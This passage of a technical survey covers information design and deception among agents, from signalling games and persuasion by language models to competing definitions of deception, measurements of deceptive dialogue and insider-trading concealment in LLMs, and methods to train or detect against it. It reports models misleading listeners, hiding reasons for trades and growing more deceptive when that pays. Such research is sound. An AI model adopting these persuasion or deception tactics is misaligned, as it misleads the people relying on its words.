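with the sum now over states and actions. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(a | s), and both formulas only multiply them by known numbers and add the results. The problem is therefore a *linear program*, which standard software can solve efficiently. In the courtroom, let x and y be the probabilities of recommending conviction for guilty and innocent defendants. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y, subject to 0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0. The constraint for acquittals holds whenever this one does. The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7, as before.

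### The Markov signalling game

To set up the linear program, someone has to know the prior and both agents' rewards. Learning agents usually start without this knowledge, and in most tasks what the recipient does now affects which states come later. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defined the *Markov signalling game* for such cases. Each step has four parts:

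1. The sender sees the state s and the recipient's observation o.
2. It sends message m with probability φ(m | s, o).
3. The recipient, which sees only o and m, takes action a with probability π(a | o, m).
4. The world moves to a new state, and both agents receive rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on the message.

The sender can only send messages, so it can affect its own reward only through what the recipient does. The two agents' interests may differ. The sender doesn't announce its scheme, so the recipient has to learn what the messages mean by playing many times.

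#### Why a message isn't an ordinary action

Let W(s, a) be the total reward the sender can expect after the recipient takes action a in state s, and let d(s, o) be how often state s and observation o occur together. The sender wants to maximise

J = Σ d(s, o) × φ(m | s, o) × π(a | o, m) × W(s, a)

An ordinary policy gradient treats the message like any other action and the recipient as part of the environment. It changes the sender's parameters in proportion to the average of Q(s, m) × ∇ log φ(m | s, o), where Q(s, m) is the reward the sender can expect after sending m. Lin and colleagues apply the product rule to both policies and get the *signalling gradient*, the average of

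W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(m | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, m)]

The second term represents how the sender's parameters affect the recipient's choices. The paper calls the ordinary gradient biased because it lacks this term.

Suppose a professor recommends every strong student, who make up a third of the total, and a fraction y of the weak ones. A company hires recommended students with probability h, and the professor scores a point for each hire. The professor's average reward is h × (1/3 + 2y/3), and the full effect of raising y is

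2h/3 + (1/3 + 2y/3) × dh/dy

The ordinary gradient contains only the first part, which is positive whenever the company hires anyone, so it pushes the professor to recommend everybody. The second part is the company's reaction. Once y exceeds 1/2, most recommended students are weak, and a company that notices will stop hiring.

The ordinary gradient is therefore biased only if the recipient's policy changes with the sender's. If the recipient's policy is fixed, dh/dy is zero and the ordinary gradient is correct. Lin and colleagues show in an appendix that the extra term can arise through the recipient's learning, as in this example, or through the message itself, which the recipient's network takes as an input. They leave the first effect for future work, and their algorithm mainly uses the second. With a fixed recipient, the algorithm estimates an effect that the ordinary term already includes,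 so the case for the signalling gradient rests more on experiments than on the argument about bias.

#### Obedience without recommendations

The revelation principle suggests using one message per action. Lin and colleagues argue against this for agents that are still learning. A recipient that hears only recommendations can either obey or ignore them. Many recommendations will be bad early in training, so the recipient soon learns to ignore them, and the agents end up in a babbling equilibrium, where messages carry no information. If the sender has more messages than it needs, and the messages describe the state, the recipient can find its own uses for them. Several messages can also come to mean the same thing, which makes a single mistake less harmful.

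They therefore extend the obedience constraints to arbitrary messages. For every pair of messages m and m′,

Σ d(s) × φ(m | s, o) × Σ [π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, m′)] × W_B(s, a) ≥ 0

where W_B is the recipient's expected total reward, the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. When the sender sends m, the recipient must do at least as well by responding to m as it would by acting as if it had heard m′. In training, the sender pays a penalty for violating these constraints. A recipient that treats all messages alike satisfies them trivially, with zero on the left. Lin and colleagues also propose requiring the left-hand side to exceed a margin ε, so that the recipient gains something by listening.

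### Letters and apples

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on the professor's problem, known as Recommendation Letter. The company gains a point for hiring a strong student and loses a point for hiring a weak one. DIAL, one of the methods compared, is designed for cooperative agents and trains the sender on feedback from the recipient. The table gives the theoretical average rewards for each outcome and the methods that reached it.

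| Outcome | Professor | Company | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires no one | 0 | 0 | Ordinary or signalling gradient alone |
| Honest letters | 0.33 | 0.33 | DIAL |
| Letters recommend just under half of the weak students | just under 0.67 | just above 0 | Either gradient with obedience constraints |

The constraints affected the results here, but the choice of gradient didn't. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because one student's case doesn't affect the next. A larger margin or a heavier penalty made the professor more honest, up to a margin of about 0.15. The game had two messages and two actions, so it doesn't test their argument for having extra messages.

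Their second task, Reaching Goals, runs for 50 steps on a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 squares. The recipient wants green apples and the sender wants red ones, but only the recipient can move. It sees its own position but neither apple, while the sender sees everything. Each agent also loses points based on the recipient's distance from the apple that agent wants. Lin and colleagues found that the signalling gradient was essential in this task, where each move affects later ones. The sender earned less when the recipient could also see the green apple, and more when the recipient couldn't even see its own position.

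### Selling advice

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, put commitment back into a similar game and let the sender charge for its advice. At the start of each episode, the sender commits to a probability p. It will recommend the recipient's best action with probability p, and the action that suits the sender best the rest of the time. The recipient will listen only if this is at least as good as acting alone, so the sender should choose

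p = (U − V_S) / (V_R − V_S)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. U is what the recipient earns alone, V_R is what it would earn from advice that always served its own interests, and V_S is what it would earn from advice that always served the sender's. If these are 12, 54 and −6, the sender needs to give the recipient's best action only 30% of the time. A recipient that can see more for itself has a higher U and gets better advice.

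The first experiment used Recommendation Letter, with a professor who commits to a scheme for 50 students at a time. The professor settled on two schemes. In one, the professor recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The other was nearly the same, but with the two messages swapped. The professor averaged 0.54 points and the company 0.06.

In the main experiment, the recipient moves around a 10 × 10 grid and earns a point for each apple. The sender earns cos θ for each apple and sin θ for each diamond, so at 0° the agents' rewards are the same and at 90° the sender is rewarded only for diamonds. Without advice, the recipient averages −21 when it can see about 10% of the grid and 12 when it can see about half. In some runs, the sender can also offer a contract that gives it a share c of the recipient's reward. If the recipient refuses, it gets no advice for that episode.

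| Recipient sees | θ | Recipient, free advice | Sender, free advice | Recipient, with contracts | Sender, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 0° | 54 | 54 | 6 | 78 |
| About 10% | 45° | 33 | 50 | 6 | 69 |
| About 10% | 90° | −6 | 48 | −3 | 35 |
| About half | 0° | 54 | 54 | 20 | 81 |
| About half | 45° | 47 | 32 | 21 | 57 |
| About half | 90° | 35 | −3 | 20 | 6 |

Contracts bring the agents' interests closer, because a sender that takes a share of the apples has a reason to help find them. When the agents' interests were fairly close, the sender mostly gave good advice. In return, it took at least 80% of the recipient's reward if the recipient saw little, and about 60% if the recipient saw more. The recipient still did better than it would have alone, but usually much worse than with free advice.

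The two agents' combined reward was also lower with contracts than without them in all twelve combinations of angle and visibility, though sometimes only slightly. A payment between the agents can't change the total, so the loss may come from offers the recipient refused.

These results assume that someone enforces the contract. Sreenivas and Larson also gave the sender both agents' best policies instead of making it learn them. Their recipients learned to use action recommendations, which suggests that recommendations can work when the recipient knows how reliable they are.

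### Persuasion in ordinary language

So far, the professor's letter has been a single bit. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models write and read actual letters. The state is a written description of a student, the message is the text of the letter, and the rewards are the same as before. The paper also includes a courtroom version, built the same way, in which a prosecutor selects from existing evidence.

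Li and colleagues left the models' parameters fixed and searched for better prompts. Each agent has a growing list of prompts, which might specify the tone of a letter or how much detail it gives. A solver calculates an equilibrium mix of the prompts found so far. A language model then looks, for each agent, for a new prompt that does better against the other's mix, and the process repeats until neither list grows. To represent commitment, they included in the recipient's prompt a copy of the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its letters. They turned the obedience constraints into a penalty, estimated from samples.

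In a version that reduced each letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend", the agents' *exploitability* had fallen to about 0.1 after ten rounds. Exploitability measures how much the agents could still gain by switching to their best responses. The senders learned to describe strong students accurately and to misdescribe some weak ones. They did nearly as well with unrestricted letters.

Removing the obedience penalty changed how often the senders misdescribed students, but removing commitment made little difference. The researchers suggest this is because a sender in repeated play has a reputation to protect. Another possible reason is that the search fitted the recipient's prompts to the sender's, so the recipient adapted to the scheme without being told about it.

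*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory to measure how persuasive models are, but its senders don't commit to a scheme. A sender argues for a claim, and a recipient model states its position on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after. With Llama 3.1 8B as the recipient, the strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, shifted the recipient's position by 0.23 points on average with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter sender's three-round shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained sender also did better against two recipients it hadn't trained with.

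These gains depend heavily on the recipient. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A recipient that understood the sender's rule could change its decisions in the sender's favour, but its beliefs couldn't shift in the sender's favour on average. A position on a seven-point scale is close to a statement of belief, so a large average shift towards whatever the sender argues for suggests that the recipient isn't allowing for the sender's motives. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the sender's persuasiveness than of its skill at designing a rule.

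### Recipients who bargain

In the standard theory, the recipient accepts any scheme that leaves it no worse off. A company that expects to hire from the same professor for years can instead refuse to hire anyone until the letters become more honest. The company loses almost nothing by refusing, because the scheme that is best for the professor gives the company almost nothing, but the professor loses every hire.

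*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats long-term persuasion as a negotiation over the signaling scheme. The sender has one advantage because it knows the state and another because it makes the first proposal. If the recipient could also commit in advance, for instance to acting only on honest letters, the sender would have to decide whether to accept those terms.

The researchers tested this by asking language models to play rational, self-interested agents. Only two of five models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the known solutions on simpler problems. In the long-term persuasion game, two agents had 0.67 points to divide. With o3 playing both sides over 12 runs, the proposer got 0.66 when the same agent always made the proposals. When the agents took turns, the one that made the final proposal got 0.49 on average, so the advantage was smaller but the split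 was still far from equal. Because the models were acting as equilibrium solvers, the results are weak evidence of how ordinary agents would bargain.

Li and colleagues saw similar behavior without instructing the models to produce it. When the same two models met repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds, the sender was fairly honest at first, then became more deceptive once deception proved advantageous. The recipient retaliated by ignoring its messages, and the sender settled on a low rate of deception.

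### When no one enforces the scheme

The main objection to information design is that deployed agents can rarely commit. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues explain, commitment requires the sender to choose a scheme before seeing the state, describe it truthfully to the recipient and then follow it. An agent that writes to a stranger's agent over the internet may have no way to prove it has done any of these. If the recipient doubts that it has, the game reverts to cheap talk.

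One reply is that repeated interaction makes commitment unnecessary, because the sender has a reputation to protect. Lin and colleagues point out that if the sender deals with a series of different recipients, this works only if the recipients can share what they learn. Otherwise the sender can announce one scheme and use another.

Mixed schemes are also hard to check. One false report exposes a sender that promised exact honesty, but the prosecutor's scheme allows some false reports. Even if the judge eventually learned whether each convicted defendant was guilty, she would need about 400 convictions to distinguish, at two standard errors, a scheme in which 50% of them are guilty from one in which 45% are. Repetition therefore supports simple, honest schemes better than the finely balanced ones that are optimal in theory.

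A sender can also commit through a published policy backed by an institution. Lin, Zhu and colleagues give grading policies and legislation as examples. The published policy specifies the scheme, but the institution still has to follow it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an institution that sometimes doesn't. With some probability the official report goes out as designed, and otherwise the sender replaces it with a message of its choice. The recipient can't tell which happened.

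In this model, partial commitment can be enough in the courtroom example. Suppose the official report goes out 80% of the time and the prosecutor substitutes "guilty" the other 20%. If the official scheme reports "guilty" for only 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, the overall share of innocent defendants reported as guilty is 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7. The judge's belief after "guilty" is still one half, and the prosecutor still gets 60% convictions. This adjustment works as long as the official report goes out at least 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. Below that, even a completely honest official scheme can't make up for the substitutions, and the judge never convicts. The judge also has to know how often substitutions happen, which may be no easier to establish than the scheme itself.

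He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, propose that the sender state its scheme during the conversation. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is lying about it. The buyer can then work out how much to trust a recommendation. One version of the method includes the calculations, and the other makes the same argument in everyday language.

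When DeepSeek-V3.1 had all the relevant probabilities and payoffs, it persuaded other models 98% of the time if it stated its scheme with calculations, 83% if it used everyday language, and less than 60% if it didn't state a scheme. Stating a scheme helped much less when the models had to infer the probabilities and payoffs from a description of the situation. The success rates were then 87% and 96% with a stated scheme, and about 85% without one.

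He et al. also tested whether recipients checked the calculations. Among recipients that knew about Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, incorrect ones 56%, and ones irrelevant to the decision 75%. Errors made the calculations less persuasive, but much of their effect seems to have come from looking rigorous.

Stating a scheme helps a recipient interpret a message but doesn't bind the sender to follow it. A seller who recommends every bad car can state the same 80% and 20% as one who really is honest a fifth of the time. The success rates show that recipients often accept such statements, which would benefit both sellers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their short conversations don't show what happens to trust over time, and that widespread use of the method could make people sceptical of any commitment a model states.

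## When influencing another agent's beliefs is deception

By most definitions, a car seller deceives the buyer if it claims to be honest about a fifth of its bad cars but recommends all of them. The definitions differ on less obvious cases because some depend on what the sender was trying to do, some on what the recipient ends up believing, and others on what the recipient loses.

### Causing a false belief on purpose

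To deceive someone, on a common philosophical view, is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli turned this into a test for AI agents, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply to two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The test uses a *structural causal game*, an influence diagram whose arrows represent causes, so that an analyst can work out what would happen if a variable had a different value. A sender S deceives a recipient T about a proposition if

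1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. An agent S intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative, so that S would be willing to switch if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

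In the *war game*, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T doesn't. S defends or retreats. T sees this and then decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it takes the action that suits its type. The table gives S's score.

| | T doesn't attack | T attacks |
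|---|---|---|
| Strong S defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong S retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S retreats | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending and would score 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. T does best not to attack an S that defends, since not attacking is the right choice 90% of the time.

A weak S that defends meets all three conditions. First, T falsely believes that S is strong. It spares S, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, but it would attack if it had seen that S was weak. Second, S intentionally causes T's decision not to attack. If T never attacked, whatever S did, a weak S would retreat and score 3 instead of defending and scoring 2, so its only reason to defend is to prevent an attack. Third, S knows that it is weak, so it doesn't share T's belief.

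This test does not depend on T's confidence. S defends whatever its type, so T still gives "strong" a probability of 0.9, as it did before S acted. By this definition, S deceives T without changing T's beliefs.

### Worse beliefs and lower rewards

Other definitions measure the effect on the recipient and leave out intention. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, divide the state of the world into facts that are each true (1) or false (0). They define *belief misalignment* as

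misalignment = (1/n) × [Σ |xᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ |xᵢ − bᵢ before|]

where xᵢ is the true value of fact i, bᵢ is the probability the listener gives it, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. The result is positive if the conversation leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than they were at the start.

An earlier paper, *Defining Deception in Decision Making* by Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), uses the listener's *regret*:

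regret = reward from acting on its original beliefs − reward from acting after the messages

The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if it is zero and altruistic if it is negative. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its text describes this version.) The reward can be what the listener earns from its task or the accuracy of its beliefs, and the second choice makes belief misalignment close to a special case. Below, "regret" means lost task reward.

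Both measures compare the recipient with how it was before the sender did anything. Sobel (2019), an economist and co-author of the original cheap-talk model, uses a different comparison in *Lying and Deception in Games*. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

for some p below 1, where the belief after n gives the truth some probability. If there are only two possible states, this means that m leaves the recipient less confident of the true state than n would have.

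Sobel distinguishes deception from lying and from damage. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning is false, regardless of how the audience interprets it. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the recipient to a better decision.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to the war game and to six other cases.

| Case | Intended false belief | Misalignment | Regret | Sobel's comparison |
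|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak S defends | yes | no | no | yes |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | yes | no |
| True but misleading selection | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Silence | yes | no | no | yes |
| False statement that helps | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Exaggeration the recipient undoes | no | no | no | no |
| Misleading movement | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the war game, T's belief and decision are the same as if it had seen nothing, so misalignment and regret are both zero. The defence is still deceptive under Sobel's definition, because a retreat would have shown that S was weak.

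In the cooperative lamp game, suppose A's camera reads red on a green day and A reports red. B's belief in green falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and B presses the wrong button. Both measures are positive even though A made an honest mistake. Averaging over many days solves this, because A's reports make B right more often overall. But averaging can also hide the harm that reports do. Under the prosecutor's scheme, the judge is right as often as without a report, so the average regret is zero even though the scheme convicts innocent people.

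A seller can mislead a buyer by choosing which true facts to mention. Suppose a house is large but damp. The buyer gives "large" and "dry" a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks that 80% of large houses are dry. The seller says only that the house is large. This reduces the buyer's total error on the two facts from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, so its beliefs are closer to the truth overall. But this buyer cares about dampness. If viewing a dry house is worth 1 point and viewing a damp one loses 2, the buyer would have stayed at home without the seller's statement, but now views the house and loses 2 points. Belief misalignment could catch this if someone chose to give dampness more weight.

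*Silence.* Suppose instead that the buyer already gives "dry" a probability of 0.9 and plans to view the house, and that the seller knows about the damp but doesn't mention it. Nothing changes for the buyer, so neither measure registers the omission. The intention test counts it as deception if the seller kept quiet to get the viewing. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) quotes a definition that covers silence, because it includes intentionally letting someone keep a false belief or preventing them from acquiring a true one.

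A false statement can help the agent that believes it. Suppose robot B is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and A tells it that the bridge is closed for a race, so B takes a detour. B's beliefs are now worse, because it has a false belief about a race and still thinks the bridge is safe. But if the detour loses B 1 point and falling would have lost it 5, its regret is −4, which counts as altruism. The Among Us crewmates who invented sightings to convict the real imposter also made helpful false statements, but theirs moved the others' main belief towards the truth.

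The language models that reported the state plus their bias were lying in Sobel's sense, if the numbers had their ordinary meaning, but they didn't deceive a recipient that subtracted the bias. When Abdulhai and colleagues need a model of the listener, they assume it takes nearly every stated fact as true. The same reports would mislead such a listener.

### Misleading movement

An agent can deceive an observer without sending any message. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) describes how to plan routes that hide which of several destinations an agent is heading for. The observer expects fairly efficient routes, so it assigns a higher probability to any destination that the agent approaches.

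Suppose an observer considers two goals equally likely, the agent's true goal and a decoy, each 6 steps away, and gives each step a weight of 1. The agent takes two steps that leave it 4 steps from the decoy and still 6 from its true goal. The observer's odds in favor of the decoy rise from 1 to e² ≈ 7.4, a probability of 0.88. If the observer expects a less efficient agent and gives each step a weight of only 0.1, the probability rises to just 0.55. An observer that expects random movement learns nothing from the route and can't be misled by it, so the agent's best policy is to go straight to its goal.

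The planner can deceive in two ways, both of which must give the agent the highest possible probability of reaching its true goal. *Exaggeration* makes the most likely decoy seem as much more likely than the true goal as possible. *Ambiguity* keeps all the goals about equally likely to the observer. An observer that sends a guard to the most likely goal would do worse after an exaggerated route than if it had guessed at the start. An ambiguous route leaves the observer's probabilities where they were, so misalignment and regret are both about zero, even though a direct route would have revealed the goal.

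Savas and colleagues showed each of 320 people part of an agent's route on a 9 × 9 grid and asked where the agent was going. The exaggerated routes led to wrong guesses 10 times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as routes from an earlier method that made only local improvements. In a simulation on Manhattan's streets, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It first headed towards the decoy when the limit was 40 minutes, but had no time to do so when the limit was 30.

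### What defenders of each definition reply

One objection to the intention definition is that nobody can observe an intention. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree otherwise. A listener could conclude that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, or that the word means "a dog, with probability 0.8". Defenders can reply that the structural definition requires no access to thoughts, because it depends only on how agents would behave if their circumstances were different. To work that out, the analyst needs a causal model of the game and must choose an alternative policy for comparison.

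The definition also excludes some cases that researchers call deception. Zhang and Zhu study a filter that has no objective of its own but falsifies an agent's observations. If a sensor is normally right 85% of the time and the filter reverses a correct reading, an agent that doesn't know about the filter lowers its belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.15. In their experiments, such filters substantially reduced the agent's rewards. An altered reading can also be right when the original was wrong, so Zhang and Zhu record separately whether each observation was false and whether the filter had changed it.

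Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem strange to equate deception with a loss of reward, but reply that a carefully chosen reward can cover white lies and true but misleading statements. Sobel treats a loss of reward as damage, which deception doesn't have to cause. For example, a doctor who withholds a painful diagnosis may deceive a patient for the patient's benefit.

It is harder to decide what to compare the recipient's beliefs with. If the comparison is with its beliefs before the message, the sender is responsible only for making them worse, so the silent house seller is not deceptive. The sender becomes responsible for what it could have said if the comparison is instead with the beliefs that other messages would have produced. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that some omissions are inevitable, because telling the whole truth may be infeasible. Sobel's definition considers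 only messages that the sender could have sent, but it still counts partial disclosure as deceptive when full disclosure was possible, even if revealing the truth would have left the sender worse off.

One way to compare the measures is to check how well they match human judgement. For the 2024 paper, 50 people rated conversations about selling a house, giving nutrition advice and making small talk. In the house-selling conversations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with lost task reward, 0.67 with lost accuracy and 0.70 with a combination of the two. The combination also had the highest correlation for the other two topics, at 0.37 and 0.48. But the researchers used regression to find the best combination, which gave it an advantage over either part alone. The moderate correlations suggest that people care about more than the listener's losses.

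### Measuring deception in language models

The 2025 paper tests language models in four kinds of conversation. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over items. The listener is not told to be suspicious. After each of the speaker's messages, a language model estimates what the listener now believes about each fact.

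Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. Their ratings correlated most strongly with belief misalignment (0.79), followed by the total size of the listener's belief changes (0.74), the share of messages that a language model judged deceptive (0.67), and the share it judged false (0.61). The paper calls the size of the belief changes "deceptive regret", although it involves no reward and counts changes towards the truth as well as away from it. Belief misalignment leads by a fairly small margin for a sample of 60 conversations, but the order supports measuring what listeners end up believing rather than counting false statements.

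According to the paper, models deceive in about 26% of messages without being instructed to, and models trained with human feedback deceive at a rate of 43%. These figures don't seem to be on the same scale. The 26% matches the average share of messages that the judge model classified as deceptive. The 43% is close to the average misalignment scores, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and which aren't shares of messages. Those scores average 0.41 for the six models trained with human feedback or similar instruction training, and 0.43 for the two models without such training.

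The Llama 3.1 models give a cleaner comparison because the paper reports results for two sizes before and after instruction training. The table shows their misalignment scores.

| Task | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

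Instruction training raised the scores for selling a house and lowered or didn't change them elsewhere. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models without instruction training were too weak at selling to benefit from misleading anyone. They also describe the instruction-trained models as often more deceptive in bargaining, but these figures don't show that.

All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. More recently, *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared single agents with teams in simulated insider trading, using seven models. In the team version, one agent passes on information, another recommends a trade, and a third makes the trade and reports on it. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, instructions, type of pressure and team set-up. They measured how often the agents traded on inside information,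 how often the report on such a trade hid the reason, and how often an agent kept up the deception when questioned. A training method called PACT reduced all three rates by more than ordinary supervised training did, and the absolute reductions were larger for teams.

Measures like these come closer to testing intention, because an agent that hides its reason for a trade had access to that reason. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) argues that strategic deception is harder to measure than falsehood because the evaluator must show that the agent was pursuing a goal. The paper lists four approaches: changing the incentive to deceive, reading the model's reasoning, checking whether the model does what it said it would, and examining its internal representations. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study based on Among Us, instead treats deception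 as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes, and measures its effect on the outcome of the game.

### Training senders not to deceive

Training can use a definition of deception that a program can check. Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways to do this. With *path-specific objectives*, the sender trains in a version of the game where its action does not affect the recipient's decision. In the war game, a weak S then learns to retreat, because defending no longer gains it anything. With *shielding*, a program tests each improved policy for deception in every possible situation, and the sender adopts the policy only if it passes.

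In their second game, the sender sees a number from 0 to 2, and the recipient has to guess it from the sender's signal. The sender usually gains when the guess is right, but 10% of the time it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. The sender can score only by influencing the recipient, so with path-specific objectives it learned nothing. With shielding, it learned to report the number honestly every time. The shield needs a safe policy to start from, though, and testing every situation would be impractical in a large game.

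In their 2025 dialogue paper, Abdulhai and colleagues applied belief misalignment as a penalty in ordinary conversation. They used PPO, a policy gradient method, to train Llama 3.1 8B as the house seller, and calculated the penalty over the whole conversation.

| Version of the model | Misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction training | 0.49 | 0.53 |
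| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| PPO with the misalignment penalty | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the paper's headline reduction of 77.6%. According to the paper, this didn't significantly sacrifice performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter. Supervised training halved the misalignment of the instruction-trained model with almost no loss of reward. The PPO model was trained on the same measure later used to test it, and only on selling houses, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other measures or tasks.

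### Noticing a sender that fits no known type

A recipient often can't control how a sender was trained, but it can check whether the sender behaves like the kind of agent it appears to be. Suppose B assumes that A passes on its camera readings, which are red half the time, and B hears "red" 20 days in a row. If B considers no other kind of sender, updating by Bayes' rule won't lead it to doubt this assumption, because 20 reds are exactly as likely as any other particular sequence. But an honest A would send between 6 and 14 reds about 96% of the time, so B has good reason to doubt that A is passing on its readings.

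Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) add this kind of check to the interactive POMDP in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. An agent in the ordinary model cannot work out how a deeper reasoner is deceiving it, but their version, the *aleph-IPOMDP*, lets the agent notice that something is wrong.

The test is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver expects one of two kinds of sender. A *threshold* sender starts with a very low offer and raises it after each refusal, up to a limit, so the receiver should refuse low offers at first. A *random* sender chooses every offer by chance, so refusing doesn't raise later offers and the receiver should accept any offer.

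A sender that reasons one level deeper can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver believes the sender is random, the sender offers very little. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so low offers don't weaken the receiver's belief. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

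The aleph-IPOMDP tests each type of sender that the receiver knows about in two ways:

- *Typical behaviour.* For a random sender, each offer should come up about as often as expected. For a sender whose offers depend on what has happened, the program simulates many sequences of offers and compares how well a file-compression program shrinks the simulated and real ones. A sequence with too much repetition compresses too well.
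- *Expected reward.* The receiver's total reward should fall within the range it would get from that type in simulations.

Twelve random offers add up to 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. One offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 adds up to 1.6, far below the usual range.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no type is left, the receiver stops using its model of the sender and refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts both players, so a deceiver that can predict this response has a reason to avoid provoking it. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

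The deceiver in the simulations still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay enough to stay within the checks' limits. With one choice of settings, the checks reduced the ratio of its total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

Deception alarms can also harm the receiver that uses them. With strict settings, the receiver often mistook a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and ended a profitable game. Some settings cut its reward from a deceiver by more than half, and no setting worked best against every sender. An unexpectedly generous sender can also trigger the alarm, unless the designer sets it to react only to losses. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that the receiver would respond less severely to an innocent mistake.

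### Steering a cautious player with true statements

Checks for odd behaviour do little against a sender that says only true things and keeps its promises. Artemov and Prud'homme (November 2026) study such a sender in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*. Player A is cautious and chooses the option with the best guaranteed payoff. Player B, the sender, can truthfully commit to some of its future moves and say nothing about the others.

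In the smallest example, A goes left or right, and B then picks one of two outcomes. A gets 0 or 2 points if it goes left, and 1 or 3 if it goes right. A goes right because that guarantees it at least 1 point, while going left guarantees only 0. B then picks the outcome it prefers, which gives A 3 points and B 2.

Now suppose B announces that if A goes left, B will pick the outcome that gives A 2 points and B 3. The left side then guarantees A 2 points and the right side still guarantees only 1, so A goes left. This raises A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

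If each player makes n decisions between two options, a game has 4ⁿ possible endings. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that B can bring about any *inducible* ending with at most n disclosures, one for each of its own moves on the path to that ending. An ending is inducible if, once A knows those moves, A is guaranteed strictly more at each of its decisions by staying on the path than by leaving it. This can rule out most endings. In one example with 16 endings, worth 0 to 15 points to A from left to right in the game tree, B can bring about only those worth 10, 11, 14 and 15. Finding the inducible ending that is best for B may be hard, because the number of paths grows exponentially with n.

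The definitions of deception disagree about the small example too. A has learned only something true, so its beliefs are no less accurate than before, and a definition based on accuracy wouldn't count this as deception. A definition based on regret would, because A's regret is 1 point. The intention definition, applied strictly, also counts it as deception. A acts as though B would pick the outcome worth 1 on the right, but would go right if it knew that B would pick the one worth 3. By the behavioural test, A therefore has a false belief that B doesn't share, and B spoke in order to make A go left.

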